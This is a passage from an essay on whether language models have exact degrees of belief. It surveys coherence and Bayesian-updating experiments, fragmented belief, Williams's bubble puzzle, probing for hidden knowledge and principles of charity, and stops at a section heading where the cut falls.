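The experiments that varied the prompt used only GPT-OSS-120B. In some, the user added an irrelevant remark, such as having had coffee that morning or feeling optimistic about the stock. Some of these remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. Even if the user's optimism was weak evidence about the stock, the answers should still have been coherent with one another, because every copy of the conversation contained the same remark. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs.

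When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, however, incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The model may have had coherent credences all along, which separate questions elicited inaccurately. Or it may have produced a coherent set of numbers only once it saw all the events together. Andrews and Sarkar make no claim about this, and warn that a model's responses may not correspond to its beliefs. An interpreter could look for evidence by checking whether the numbers given together also predict the model's other behaviour, such as which bets it accepts.

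### Repairing incoherent numbers

If a model's answers are only slightly incoherent, an interpreter might treat the nearest coherent numbers as its credences. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The last should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrower range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever happens.

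For these three events alone, raising the two smaller numbers and lowering the largest by 0.0111 each restores coherence. The repaired probabilities are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, and this repair keeps the largest change to any one number as small as possible. An interpreter who minimises the total change instead can close the gap of 0.0334 by raising either of the smaller numbers, lowering the largest, or combining these changes. All of these options involve the same total change, so the probability of the wide range may end up anywhere from 0.7833 to 0.8167. The repaired credence therefore depends on the measure of distance, and the model's answers don't determine which measure to use.

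Dragonevskiy's reason for minimising the sum of the squared changes is that it reduces the total squared error of the forecasts whatever happens. In the example, it gives the same repair as minimising the largest change, and lowers the total squared error by about 0.0004 wherever the return falls. The lower error is a good reason for someone using the forecasts to adopt the repaired numbers, but it isn't evidence that the model believed them.

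Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different measure, based on a market in which errors near 0 and 1 are especially expensive. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that Fincher directed the film and 0.25 that he didn't. Lowering both numbers equally until they sum to 1 gives 0.85 that he did. Under their measure, the two answers are reconciled by taking the geometric mean of the odds they imply that he did, 19 to 1 and 3 to 1, which gives a probability of about 0.88.

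They also built a forecaster that runs related questions through GPT-4o-mini, repairs the answers and outputs the repaired forecast. The repair made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. This doesn't contradict Dragonevskiy's result, which concerns the total error over a set of questions and allows the error on a single question to rise. The repaired number also depends on which answers are compared. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question, repairing the first wording against the second gives 0.55, while repairing the second against the third gives 0.65.

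### Other tests of coherence

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on ten rules of probability. They counted answers as a failure if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the event-negation pairs drawn from forecasting websites. Across forecasters, consistency on the rule P(A)·P(B|A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions from those websites. But on questions drawn from news articles, forecasters that were more consistent on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. A model can satisfy several of the ten rules by answering 50% to every question, so passing a few of them is weak evidence of coherence.

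Newer models do better, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X | z),

where *z* is something the model has to infer. For example, the model reads the track record of a news source and has to judge whether the source is careful. If it gives 0.6 to the source being careful, 0.9 to a report being true if so and 0.5 if not, it should give the report 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Each question again went to a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such sums by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average.

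Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether inconsistencies persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's remained. If a model's answers scatter around coherent values, an interpreter can treat those values as its credences and the scatter as noise, but she can't if the same two answers conflict in every wording.

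Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much more incoherence when they asked three models about real future events, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on the website Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules: two descriptions of one event should get the same probability, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive options should add up to 1, and a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B did so in only one.

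These results may differ from Potash's partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro is much older than GPT-6.1 Sol. The tasks also differ. Some of Potash's prompts stated every probability, so a model could recalculate the answer each time and get the same result. A model asked about next year's films has to rely on what it learned in training, and different questions may draw on different parts of what it learned.

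### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule extends coherence to changes in credence over time. Under the rule, someone who learns new evidence multiplies her odds on a proposition by how many times more likely the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. Suppose a model's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and it reads a film credit that is four times as likely if he did as if he didn't. Its odds should rise to 12 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. If it had started at 0.70, it should reach only about 0.90. So an interpreter who knew that a model followed the rule could use its later credences to check the earlier ones.

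*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when the prompt included good evidence for the right answer. It fell to 0.71 when the evidence was irrelevant, although irrelevant evidence should leave a credence unchanged. But some of the model's answers also changed, and its accuracy dropped from 67% to 53%, so the averages don't always compare confidence in the same proposition.

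*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models with only pretraining, larger ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. It measured the correlation between the changes in a model's probabilities and the changes the rule requires. A model whose changes were always half the required size would have a perfect correlation, so a high score is better evidence for the direction and relative size of the changes than for any exact credence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure and found that the correlation declined over long interactions.

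A Bayesian must also expect her future credence to equal, on average, her current one. If her credence is 0.75 now and will become either 0.9 or 0.3 after she reads a page, she must give a probability of 0.75 to its becoming 0.9, so that the average is still 0.75. Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models violated this condition in controlled experiments, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts.

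Language models apply Bayes' rule much more accurately with reasoning. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and told models how probable each family was at first and how probable each experimental result was for each family. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the right family as the most probable but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they calculated almost exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. This shows that they can do the calculation when given the numbers, but not that their own credences change in this way.

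In another experiment, a version of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues took the probability of each answer from the models themselves. This comes closer to testing the models' own credences. Gemma 4 31B, using reasoning, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

People are supposed to have coherent beliefs, even if they often don't. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the same is true of some language models but not others. A model with only pretraining learns to predict text written by people who disagree with each other. If enough of them say that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and enough say that he didn't, the model may predict the text perfectly and still give both claims a probability above one half. This wouldn't make the model irrational, because it isn't supposed to have coherent beliefs.

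Dragonevskiy makes a similar point with a simple model of the training text. Suppose half of it comes from an author who says that Fincher directed the film and half from one who denies it, and that 70% of the first author's writing is formal, compared with 30% of the second's. A perfect predictor of this text gives Fincher a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one, so a bettor could buy a ticket at 30 cents and sell it at 70. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the style of a text is evidence of who wrote it, even though the formality of a user's question is not evidence of who directed the film.

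Hofweber and colleagues argue that models trained to be truthful ought to be coherent, using an argument from James Joyce. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that has a better Brier score however things turn out. So a subject that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

Joyce's argument gives an interpreter a reason to regard a chatbot's incoherence as a mistake, but not a way to correct it. Many coherent sets of probabilities are more accurate than the forecast of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 whatever happens, and the argument provides no reason to treat any one of them as the model's real opinion. Hofweber and colleagues add that incoherent answers are hard to diagnose even in a model trained for truthfulness, because they might be failures of rationality or might accurately reflect the incoherent text it learned from.

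Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the argument to updating. They hold that language models don't yet have to follow Bayes' rule, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. This seems too strict, at least for conversations, because they count what people learn from what others tell them as evidence, and a user who pastes an article into a chat is telling the model something.

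Developers could also train models for coherence directly. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee the model a loss. This cut the opponent's profit from bets on questions and their negations by a factor of about a hundred. But half the runs ended with uninformative answers until he added a term to the training objective that rewarded calibration. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost maximally confident on most questions. A probability function can easily represent a model that assigns almost every statement a probability near 0 or 1, but it may contain little information about how the model's confidence varies.

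### Human incoherence

People also violate the probability axioms. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge it more probable that two claims are both true than that one of them is. We still describe people as fairly confident or nearly certain, so incoherence alone can't rule out degrees of belief.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities given by GPT-4 and three other models of the time had errors that followed much the same pattern as people's. The models were asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a randomly chosen day in England. When the answers were combined into sums that should equal zero, the results were further from zero the more the number of terms added differed from the number subtracted. Repeated answers to the same question also varied most when they were near 0.5, as people's do.

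Psychologists have explained the human pattern by supposing that coherent probabilities lie beneath the incoherent reports. In the Bayesian Sampler model, a person imagines *N* cases, counts how many fit the event, and then pulls the result towards one half. If *θ* is the underlying probability and *β* is the strength of the pull, her average report is

(N·θ + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose *N* is 8 and *β* is 1, and her underlying probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3 for two exclusive events and 0.7 for one or the other. She will report 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66 on average. The first two add up to 0.76, which is 0.10 more than the third. But an interpreter who accepts the theory can use that difference to work out how strong the pull is and recover her exact underlying probabilities.

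This is a promising way to justify exact credences, because it uses incoherence in the reports as evidence about how to correct them. It would work for a language model if the same distortion affected all its answers. Potash's results suggest that the distortion in current models is less uniform. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly consistent on most of his items and persistently wrong on a few, which a uniform pull towards one half would not explain. The theory also has a rival, in which random noise causes the pattern of incoherence, and Zhu and Griffiths could not clearly distinguish the two using the models' answers.

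### Fragmented belief

Several philosophers hold that a subject's beliefs can be divided into fragments that are each coherent but don't form a coherent whole. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different fragments guided him on different occasions, and he never used all three beliefs at once. Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984).

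Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each of which guides a particular kind of choice. For example, someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may agree at once that "dreamt" is one, because she can use the information for one task but not the other. Likewise, a model could have an exact credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed a particular film for answering "Did he direct it?" and an exact credence of 0.65 that he did for answering "Is it false that he directed it?"

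Dividing a model's credences into fragments risks making exact credences too easy to assign. Any single number from 0 to 1 fits some probability function, so an interpreter who used a separate fragment for each question could fit any set of answers. Fourteen functions for 14 answers are no simpler than a list of the answers, so by Dennett's test they would not capture a real pattern. A fragment is worth attributing only if it covers many questions and the interpreter can tell in advance which fragment will guide the next answer.

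Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models' degrees of belief don't differ very much between purposes, since a single degree of belief predicted both reports and decisions. It is more plausible that models' degrees of belief differ between conversations. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models are incoherent across conversations because nothing carries a common set of judgments from one to the next. That explanation fits their own results, but it accounts less well for Andrews and Sarkar's, because the conversations in that study were identical until the final question.

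Coherence within a conversation may also be easier to achieve than it looks, since a model that has already given one probability only has to subtract it from 1. Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that Fincher directed the film, and then how likely it is that he didn't. The model answers 0.75 and then 0.25. When the user asks in the opposite order in a separate conversation, it answers 0.35 and then 0.65. Both conversations are coherent. An interpreter can assign the model an exact credence that Fincher directed the film in each conversation, but she can't say whether that credence was 0.75 or 0.65 before the user asked anything.

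## Knowledge a model stores but does not show in behaviour

A language model's weights store information from its training text on a vast range of subjects, but no user has asked the model about most of it, so a researcher sees very little of it in the model's behaviour. For example, all the answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected concerned stock returns, so they don't help a researcher work out any model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

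This matters because an interpreter can't calculate the remaining credences from the ones she has tested, since the axioms of probability constrain them very little.

### How little coherence settles

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in *A*, that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and 0.6 in *B*, that the film came out in 1999. Its credence that both are true must satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

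The two probabilities add up to 1.3, so the conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.3. It can't be more probable than *B* alone, so any value from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent. The interpreter therefore can't tell how the model should respond to new evidence either. If the model learned that *A* was true, its credence in *B* should become P(A and B)/P(A), which could be anything from 0.43 to 0.86. For a logically unrelated proposition *C*, such as that the Danube flows through Belgrade, the two credences allow any value from 0 to 1.

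The gap grows quickly with the number of propositions. Twenty logically independent propositions have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of truth and falsity. A full probability function gives each combination a probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, which leaves 1,048,575 numbers to find. Asking about each proposition separately gives 20 numbers, and asking about every pair gives another 190.

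An interpreter could fill in the remaining credences by assuming that the propositions are independent. The model's credence in both *A* and *B* would then be 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. But this assumes the model believes that learning who directed the film is no guide to when it came out, and the twenty answers are no evidence that it does. Savage's theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes that the subject ranks every possible act, including bets on every combination of propositions.

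### The bubble puzzle

More questions would narrow these gaps, but J. Robert G. Williams's *Representational Scepticism* (2016) describes one that no number of questions could close. Karl, the subject of Lewis's thought experiment, sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end to send the notes flying up so he can catch them. The sensible interpretation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in an ordinary world where hitting the seesaw will make him rich. But it would explain his action equally well if he believed that the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wanted to be rich in a world like that.

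Karl's "bubble" is the region in which he gets his evidence and acts. Williams groups possible worlds into cells, with two worlds in the same cell if nothing Karl could perceive or do would distinguish them. He uses Jeffrey's decision theory, which averages over the ways an action could turn out. If two interpretations agree on the probability and value of every cell, they give every action the same value and continue to agree as Karl receives new evidence.

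The interpreter can therefore rearrange credences within a cell without affecting any prediction about what Karl will do. Suppose one cell contains an ordinary world, with a credence of 0.39 and a value of 10, and its bubble twin, with a credence of 0.01 and a value of 2. The cell's probability is 0.40 and its value is

(0.39 × 10 + 0.01 × 2) / 0.40 = 9.8.

Swapping the two worlds' credences and values leaves both totals unchanged but makes Karl 39 times as confident of the bubble world as of the ordinary one. The interpreter could also leave his credences within the cell undefined, and he would behave the same way.

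Lewis sketched this argument in 1984 and Brian Weatherson restated it in 2013, but Williams first worked it out in detail. He found that whether it succeeds depends on the decision theory. Causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted, weights the outcomes of an action by the subject's credences about background conditions that the action can't affect. Swapping individual worlds changes those credences, so Lewis's version of the argument fails. Williams avoids this problem by swapping whole background conditions, together with everything the subject expects to happen under each.

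The bubble could be very small for a model that only receives and produces text. Suppose its evidence is only that certain text has arrived, and its only actions are producing text. Then an interpretation on which it is 0.75 confident that Fincher directed the film has rivals that attribute quite different opinions about films but the same expectations about text. How serious this is depends on what counts as evidence. Williams points out that the bubble is much larger if a subject's evidence includes facts about distant objects, and perhaps a model's evidence includes whatever a truthful user tells it about the world.

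Offering a model hypothetical choices doesn't enlarge its bubble. The comparisons Mazeika and colleagues used seem to extend a model's choices to almost anything. Williams considers a similar case in which God offers someone a choice between a proposition and its negation. Even then, the person's immediate act is to indicate a choice to God, just as the model's immediate act is to output "A" or "B".

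Williams thinks that if several interpretations are equally good, it is indeterminate which is correct. He accepts that some beliefs are indeterminate, but he does not accept that it is indeterminate whether we are thinking of distant stars or only of how things look from inside a bubble. He therefore favours adding requirements for a correct interpretation, and the principle of charity is one candidate.

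### Unasked questions

An interpreter who used a model's dispositions as well as its actual behaviour could solve the counting problem if each question revealed a credence that the model already had. A researcher can ask a fresh copy of the model about any of the 1,048,576 combinations, so there is an answer it would give about each one, whether or not anyone asks. Using dispositions doesn't help with the bubble puzzle, because Williams already allows the interpreter to know all of Karl's dispositions to choose in the light of his evidence.

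People have many beliefs that they aren't thinking about. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, as Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He calls this a dispositional belief, and calls a belief that is active at the time an occurrent one. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. If so, a model could have credences about many things even when nobody was using it.

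But someone can be disposed to give an answer without already believing it. A woman who has never multiplied 17 by 24 can work out in a few seconds that the product is 408. She was disposed to form this belief when asked, but it would be odd to say that she had it all along. Likewise, if a friend asks her how likely it is that Fincher has visited Belgrade, she will probably form a credence as she thinks about it. An interpreter who gets a number from a model has to decide whether the model's case is more like hers or the sleeper's.

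The comparison with a sleeper also assumes that the same subject exists before and after the question, as the sleeper is the same person before and after she wakes. If credences belong to conversations, no subject exists to have a credence before the first prompt.

### The effect of a cue

The wording of a question can affect the answer. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" supplies a name that the model has to produce itself when asked "Who directed *Fight Club*?" In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a very small hint, the first token of the correct answer. They gave trivia questions to 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and began each model's answer with that token. When the correct answer had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors the models made without it.

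The hint also gives the models information, as Sok and colleagues recognise, so this result doesn't establish that they already knew the answers but couldn't get started. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Suppose her credences before the hint are 0.88 in London, 0.10 in Paris and 0.02 in Prague. The hint rules out London, so her credence in Paris should rise to 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83. Someone can therefore answer correctly after a hint even if her credence in the answer was very low before it.

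To separate these explanations, Sok and colleagues gave four of the models correct and incorrect first tokens for the same question. The incorrect token began a different answer of the same type, such as another city, and the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities. Either token usually changed the answer. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer 74% of the time after a correct token and 78% after an incorrect one. But the models continued the correct token with more confidence than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

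This is good evidence that the weights contained information about the correct answer, but weaker evidence that the models believed it. In a search over possible first characters, Llama-3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. The natural interpretation is that it had some credence in the right answer but more in the wrong one, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

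### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model gets wrong because it never stored them from facts it stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than four million answers. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it also did well on each of four questions asked without that text.

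GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. These failures were much more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

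Two of the four questions reversed the order in which Wikipedia presented the fact. Berglund and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may answer correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. One explanation was that the model had stored a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk but none in the other direction.

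Calderon and colleagues found that models still have trouble with reversed questions, but that this now looks more like a failure of recall. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from about nine points to two. When the 13 models could choose from a list of answers, none did noticeably worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. These results don't show that a model can reverse a fact it has read in only one direction, because the researchers didn't control the training data, which may have included many of the facts in both directions.

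For an interpreter, the two questions about Oasis concern the same proposition. If she measured credence by recall, she would have to assign that proposition a high credence from one question and a low credence from the other. It is better to say that a model can be confident that Oasis played at the Boardwalk and still fail to name them, like the person in Elga and Rayo's example who recognises the word "dreamt" but can't come up with it. The multiple-choice results support this, although a list of answers also gives the model a hint.

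Rewording a question without reversing it had less effect. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between wordings close to the Wikipedia text and more natural ones, and found no significant difference in performance. But changes on individual facts could have cancelled out across the whole set. These results also do not show that confidence was unaffected, since Kim and Kang found that changing the wording could change a model's confidence even when its answer stayed the same.

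Encoding a fact is also different from believing it. A model might complete a passage from a novel, or from a famous hoax, as accurately as one from an encyclopedia. The criterion for encoding doesn't measure degrees of belief either, because it treats a model that succeeds in five of eight attempts the same as one that succeeds in all eight.

### What reasoning adds

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions didn't require combining several facts, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Reasoning also made correct answers more consistent over repeated attempts, which suggests that it did more than produce a wider variety of guesses.

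If that is right, an answer given after reasoning may reflect information the model already had, but the model's confidence in that answer may still be new. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning makes some otherwise unreachable answers available, but that a model that invents facts along the way is more likely to end with a wrong answer. Suppose a model correctly recalls the cast of *Fight Club* in one conversation and ends with a credence of 0.9 that Fincher directed it, but in a second conversation invents an interview with another director and ends with 0.6. We cannot tell from either number what the model's credence was before it started to reason. In terms of Keeling and Street's distinction, a researcher who records 0.9 has elicited a probability, but may not have measured a credence the model already had.

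What a model recalls also depends on how its developers trained it to reason and what the prompt tells it to do. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. By default, the models didn't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and further training could improve this reasoning. A model may therefore have several dispositions concerning a single proposition. It might bet as if its credence were 0.6 when it answers immediately, 0.8 after its usual reasoning and 0.9 when the user tells it to think step by step.

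Suppose a model's immediate answers fit a credence of 0.6 and its answers after reasoning fit 0.9. If a person answered this way, we would usually say that her credence was 0.6 and rose as she thought. That suggests using the model's immediate answers to measure its credence before it reasoned, but those answers leave out much of what the model has stored. An interpreter who wants the credence to reflect all the model's information has a reason to prefer 0.9, while one who wants to explain its quick decisions has a reason to prefer 0.6.

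### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't show up even when researchers ask the same question many times. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. If some method gives each answer a score, the model's knowledge according to that method is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

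They compared three methods that use only the model's output probabilities with one that uses its activations. The first three score an answer by the probability of generating it, by that probability adjusted for length, and by the probability of "True" when the model judges the proposed answer. The fourth uses a probe they trained to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If *K* is higher for the probe than for every output-based method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

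The researchers tested three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave a higher *K* than the best output method for all three models and all four types of question. The difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

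For about 7% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. The model's ordinary answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 23.7% when Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the sampled answers, but it reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the list.

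One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. It gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Only the probe ranked the two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the incorrect ones.

But the probe's scores can't be the model's credences, at least if its credences are coherent. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, although anyone who thinks that Volvo Buses makes the bus should be at least as confident that Volvo does. *K* also doesn't depend on the exact scores, since halving them all would still leave the correct answers first. The results therefore support the claim that the model had information favouring Volvo, but they don't show how confident it was.

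The information may not be completely hidden from behaviour either. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible output-based method, but could test only a few. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be facts that a model can recall in the right context. Perhaps Gemma 2 would have produced "Volvo Buses" if given the start of an article about Swedish buses. If so, an interpreter could use that behaviour as evidence of a belief.

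If information stored in a model would not affect its behaviour in any context, an interpretationist has little reason to call it a belief. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a system's attitudes depend on patterns in its behaviour as a whole, and that it needs no particular internal state to have those attitudes. By the same reasoning, an internal state that makes no difference to those patterns isn't enough for a belief. Similarly, a tree has no credence about its age, even though its rings contain exact information about it.

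## What charity adds when behaviour leaves the number open

Suppose that nothing a language model does, or would do in any situation, shows how confident it is that David Fincher has visited Belgrade. Every credence from 0 to 1 then fits its behaviour equally well, and an interpreter must use the principle of charity to choose one. Philosophers have developed the principle in at least four ways, which give different results in this case.

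### Four principles of charity

Under one version of charity, the interpreter makes as many of the subject's beliefs true as she can. If Fincher has been to Belgrade, she credits the model with believing that he has. This works badly for degrees of belief because the most accurate credence in a truth is 1. She would have to interpret the model as certain of every truth about which its behaviour gives no evidence, including truths that its training text never mentions. She would assign these credences from the facts alone, without needing to know what the model has read.

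In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) objected to Davidson's charity even when it is applied to people. He argued that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he thought absurd. After surveying the tradition from Quine to Lewis, Siantonas (2023) concludes that we make the best sense of people by interpreting them as believing well rather than truly. Siantonas also examines Timothy Williamson's proposal to attribute as much knowledge as possible. That avoids treating the model as certain of things it has no information about. But if the model doesn't know whether Fincher has been to Belgrade, maximising the knowledge we attribute to it gives no reason to prefer a credence of 0.7 to one of 0.8.

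A second version of charity maximises structural rationality, the coherence that Davidson demanded of a subject's attitudes. Coherence alone allows any credence about Belgrade. Davidson also had a principle of correspondence, which, according to a guide from Lander University, has the speaker respond to the same features of the world as we would.

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. In Dennett's wording, quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, the interpreter attributes the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Lewis's version of charity was similar. To apply the principle, the interpreter has to imagine what she would think about Belgrade after reading trillions of words, which nobody has done. She should also expect to make some mistakes. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives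 a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, but many doctors have put it at 95%. If the interpreter would make the same mistake, the principle requires her to attribute a degree of belief of 0.95 to the model.

Under the remaining version of charity, the interpreter attributes the credence that the subject's evidence supports, here 0.02. This version treats the subject as substantively rational, meaning that it has the attitudes its evidence and reasons support. It is the most promising version for an interpretationist who wants exact numbers, because it can favour one coherent credence over another without making the model certain of every truth.

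### Williams's theory

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, takes facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies as basic. On his theory, the correct interpretation of a subject is the one that makes the subject most rational. Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates this with Sally, an early human who has no language. When an enemy throws a rock at her, she moves out of its path, presumably because she believes it is coming towards her and wants to avoid it. But she would also have moved if she believed the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her and thought that moving would make it turn round. Those attitudes are coherent too, but nothing she has seen supports them. Williams needs substantive rationality for the same reason in the bubble puzzle, where many coherent interpretations fit the subject's behaviour.

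The theory also applies when behaviour doesn't show what the subject believes. In *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, Pautz (2021) points out that the most rational interpretation assigns the beliefs that fit the subject's reasons when no behavioural dispositions count against it. If a model's evidence supports a credence of 0.34 that Fincher has visited Belgrade, and nothing in its behaviour conflicts with that, its credence is 0.34.

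In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers doubts that this kind of rationality helps to determine what anyone believes. He argues that we can easily imagine someone who never learns from experience, but can hardly imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. He would solve the bubble puzzle by saying that thoughts get their content from perception. On this view, someone who can see that two things are a metre apart can also think about things far beyond her view. That may settle what she is thinking about, but not how confident she is that anything is out there. So if Chalmers is right, charity can't determine the missing number.

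But his example doesn't show that he is right. He says that people who don't learn from experience would behave oddly, and an interpreter could use that behaviour to work out their unreasonable beliefs. Williams's theory allows this. The harder case is a subject whose behaviour shows nothing about one of her beliefs. It is not clear that we can imagine her credence in that belief being unreasonable rather than reasonable.

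### What counts as a model's evidence

Williams defines Sally's evidence by the functions of her perceptual states, such as a state whose function is to occur when something is moving towards her. He can't define it as whatever she already believes, because he is trying to explain what makes her believe things. A language model that receives only text has no such perceptual states, so its evidence might be the current conversation, the training text or nothing at all.

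In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams accepts that a subject has reasons for belief only if it has a well-functioning system whose purpose is to produce true beliefs. He imagines an exact duplicate of Sally that forms by chance in a lifeless world. Since nothing in the duplicate has a function, her experience of something round and red gives her no reason to believe that it is there. Pretraining does give a language model a function, but that function is to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues denied beliefs to models with only pretraining for much the same reason. If later training for truthful answers supplies the right purpose, a chatbot can have evidence, though perhaps only on some subjects, because developers can check a model's arithmetic much more easily than its opinions about history.

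If the beliefs belong to a conversation, its most obvious evidence is its own text. But the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?" contains almost no information about the answer. On that evidence alone, being 95% confident in Fincher would be as unreasonable as being 95% confident in Coppola. An interpreter could say that the conversation begins with credences it got from training and then revises them, but she would have to say which starting credences are reasonable.

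If the training text counts as evidence, confidence in Fincher is reasonable. The model no longer has that text, only weights that each document slightly changed. Most of us can't remember where we learned that Paris is the capital of France either, and we are still justified in believing it. But *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a model that answers immediately usually hasn't weighed the evidence. It gives the answer found in Wikipedia and similar texts because training favoured that answer. If developers trained a model on one article five times, they would probably strengthen its tendency to repeat the article, although the repetitions added no evidence.

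The training text and the conversation together are the best candidate for a chatbot's evidence. An interpreter who accepts this still has to work out what all that text supports.

### Counting documents

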